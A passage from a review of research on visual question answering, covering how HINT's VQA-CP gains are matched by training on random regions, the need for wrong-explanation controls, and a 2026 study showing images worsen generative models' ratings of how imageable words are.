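| random, the same throughout training | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| random, changed in every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between training on relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. The versions of HINT trained on irrelevant or random regions also got the same test questions right or wrong as the original about 90 per cent of the time.

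Shrestha and colleagues explain the gain as a side effect of making training harder. The additional penalty keeps the model from fitting the training answers as closely, so it loses some of the language priors, which helps on VQA-CP. HINT lowered accuracy on the VQA-CP training set from 84.0 to 73.9 per cent. In their experiments, it also lowered accuracy on VQA v2, where the priors stay the same, from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent. Selvaraju and colleagues had found a small rise on VQA v2, but they had trained on all the questions, not only those with human maps.

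To test this explanation, they dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushes the scores of all possible answers, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying the penalty to a fixed 1 per cent of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CP to 48.9 per cent, more than HINT had achieved with human maps.

A higher score on VQA-CP is therefore no evidence that a model has learned to use the right part of the image. The experiment doesn't show that the gradients were bad explanations, or that human maps had no effect on them. When HINT used relevant regions, the box that most affected a correct answer was among the three most relevant boxes 29.76 per cent of the time, more often than when it used irrelevant or random regions. But this better grounding evidently didn't improve accuracy. Experiments that try to improve a model through its explanations need a control with deliberately wrong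 explanations, just as a deletion test needs a control with a random deletion order.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such training was never tested fairly. The detector often failed to recognise the object a question was about, so there was no suitable box to rely on. Researchers also labelled boxes as relevant if they overlapped with the right place, regardless of what the detector had recognised in them. In GQA's training set, this marked an average of 5.4 boxes per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when the content also had to match. The criticism agrees with Kervadec and colleagues' view that poor visual input is a major obstacle. It does not settle whether better labels would help, and it gives no reason to trust VQA-CP gains that random regions can reproduce. Reich and colleagues' test, which changes the objects a model receives,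 is a more direct check.

### Generative models with missing, empty or misleading images

Language priors still affect newer models. Fang and colleagues showed in 2026 experiments that generative models can keep a guess based on the text even when the image contradicts it. Models also make the opposite mistake, letting an image change an answer that should depend on the text alone.

In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked five generative models, all from 2025 or earlier, to rate from 1 to 7 how easily a word evokes a mental image. The rating concerns the word itself, so an accompanying picture should make no difference. They showed the models words alone, with a white or random-noise picture, with a photograph retrieved for the word, or with a photograph retrieved for a different word, and compared the models' ratings with people's.

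Four of the five models rated words that people find hard to picture less accurately with a photograph retrieved for the word than with no picture. Qwen2.5-VL's typical error on these words rose from 1.64 to 2.34 points with the photograph, but was 1.65 with a white picture. For words that are easy to picture, the photograph reduced its error from 1.11 to 1.01. Matching photographs tended to push the ratings up, as if the existence of a picture proved that the word was easy to picture. Mismatched photographs did not consistently push the ratings up or down.

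When 50 participants rated 500 of the words with white pictures or retrieved photographs, they didn't make the same mistake to a comparable degree. Telling the models to consider only the text reduced their errors, most clearly for abstract and hard-to-picture words. Rating words is very different from answering questions about a photograph, and newer models may do better. But the results illustrate a limit of input ablation, which would correctly show that the image influenced the models' ratings but not that it should have had no influence.
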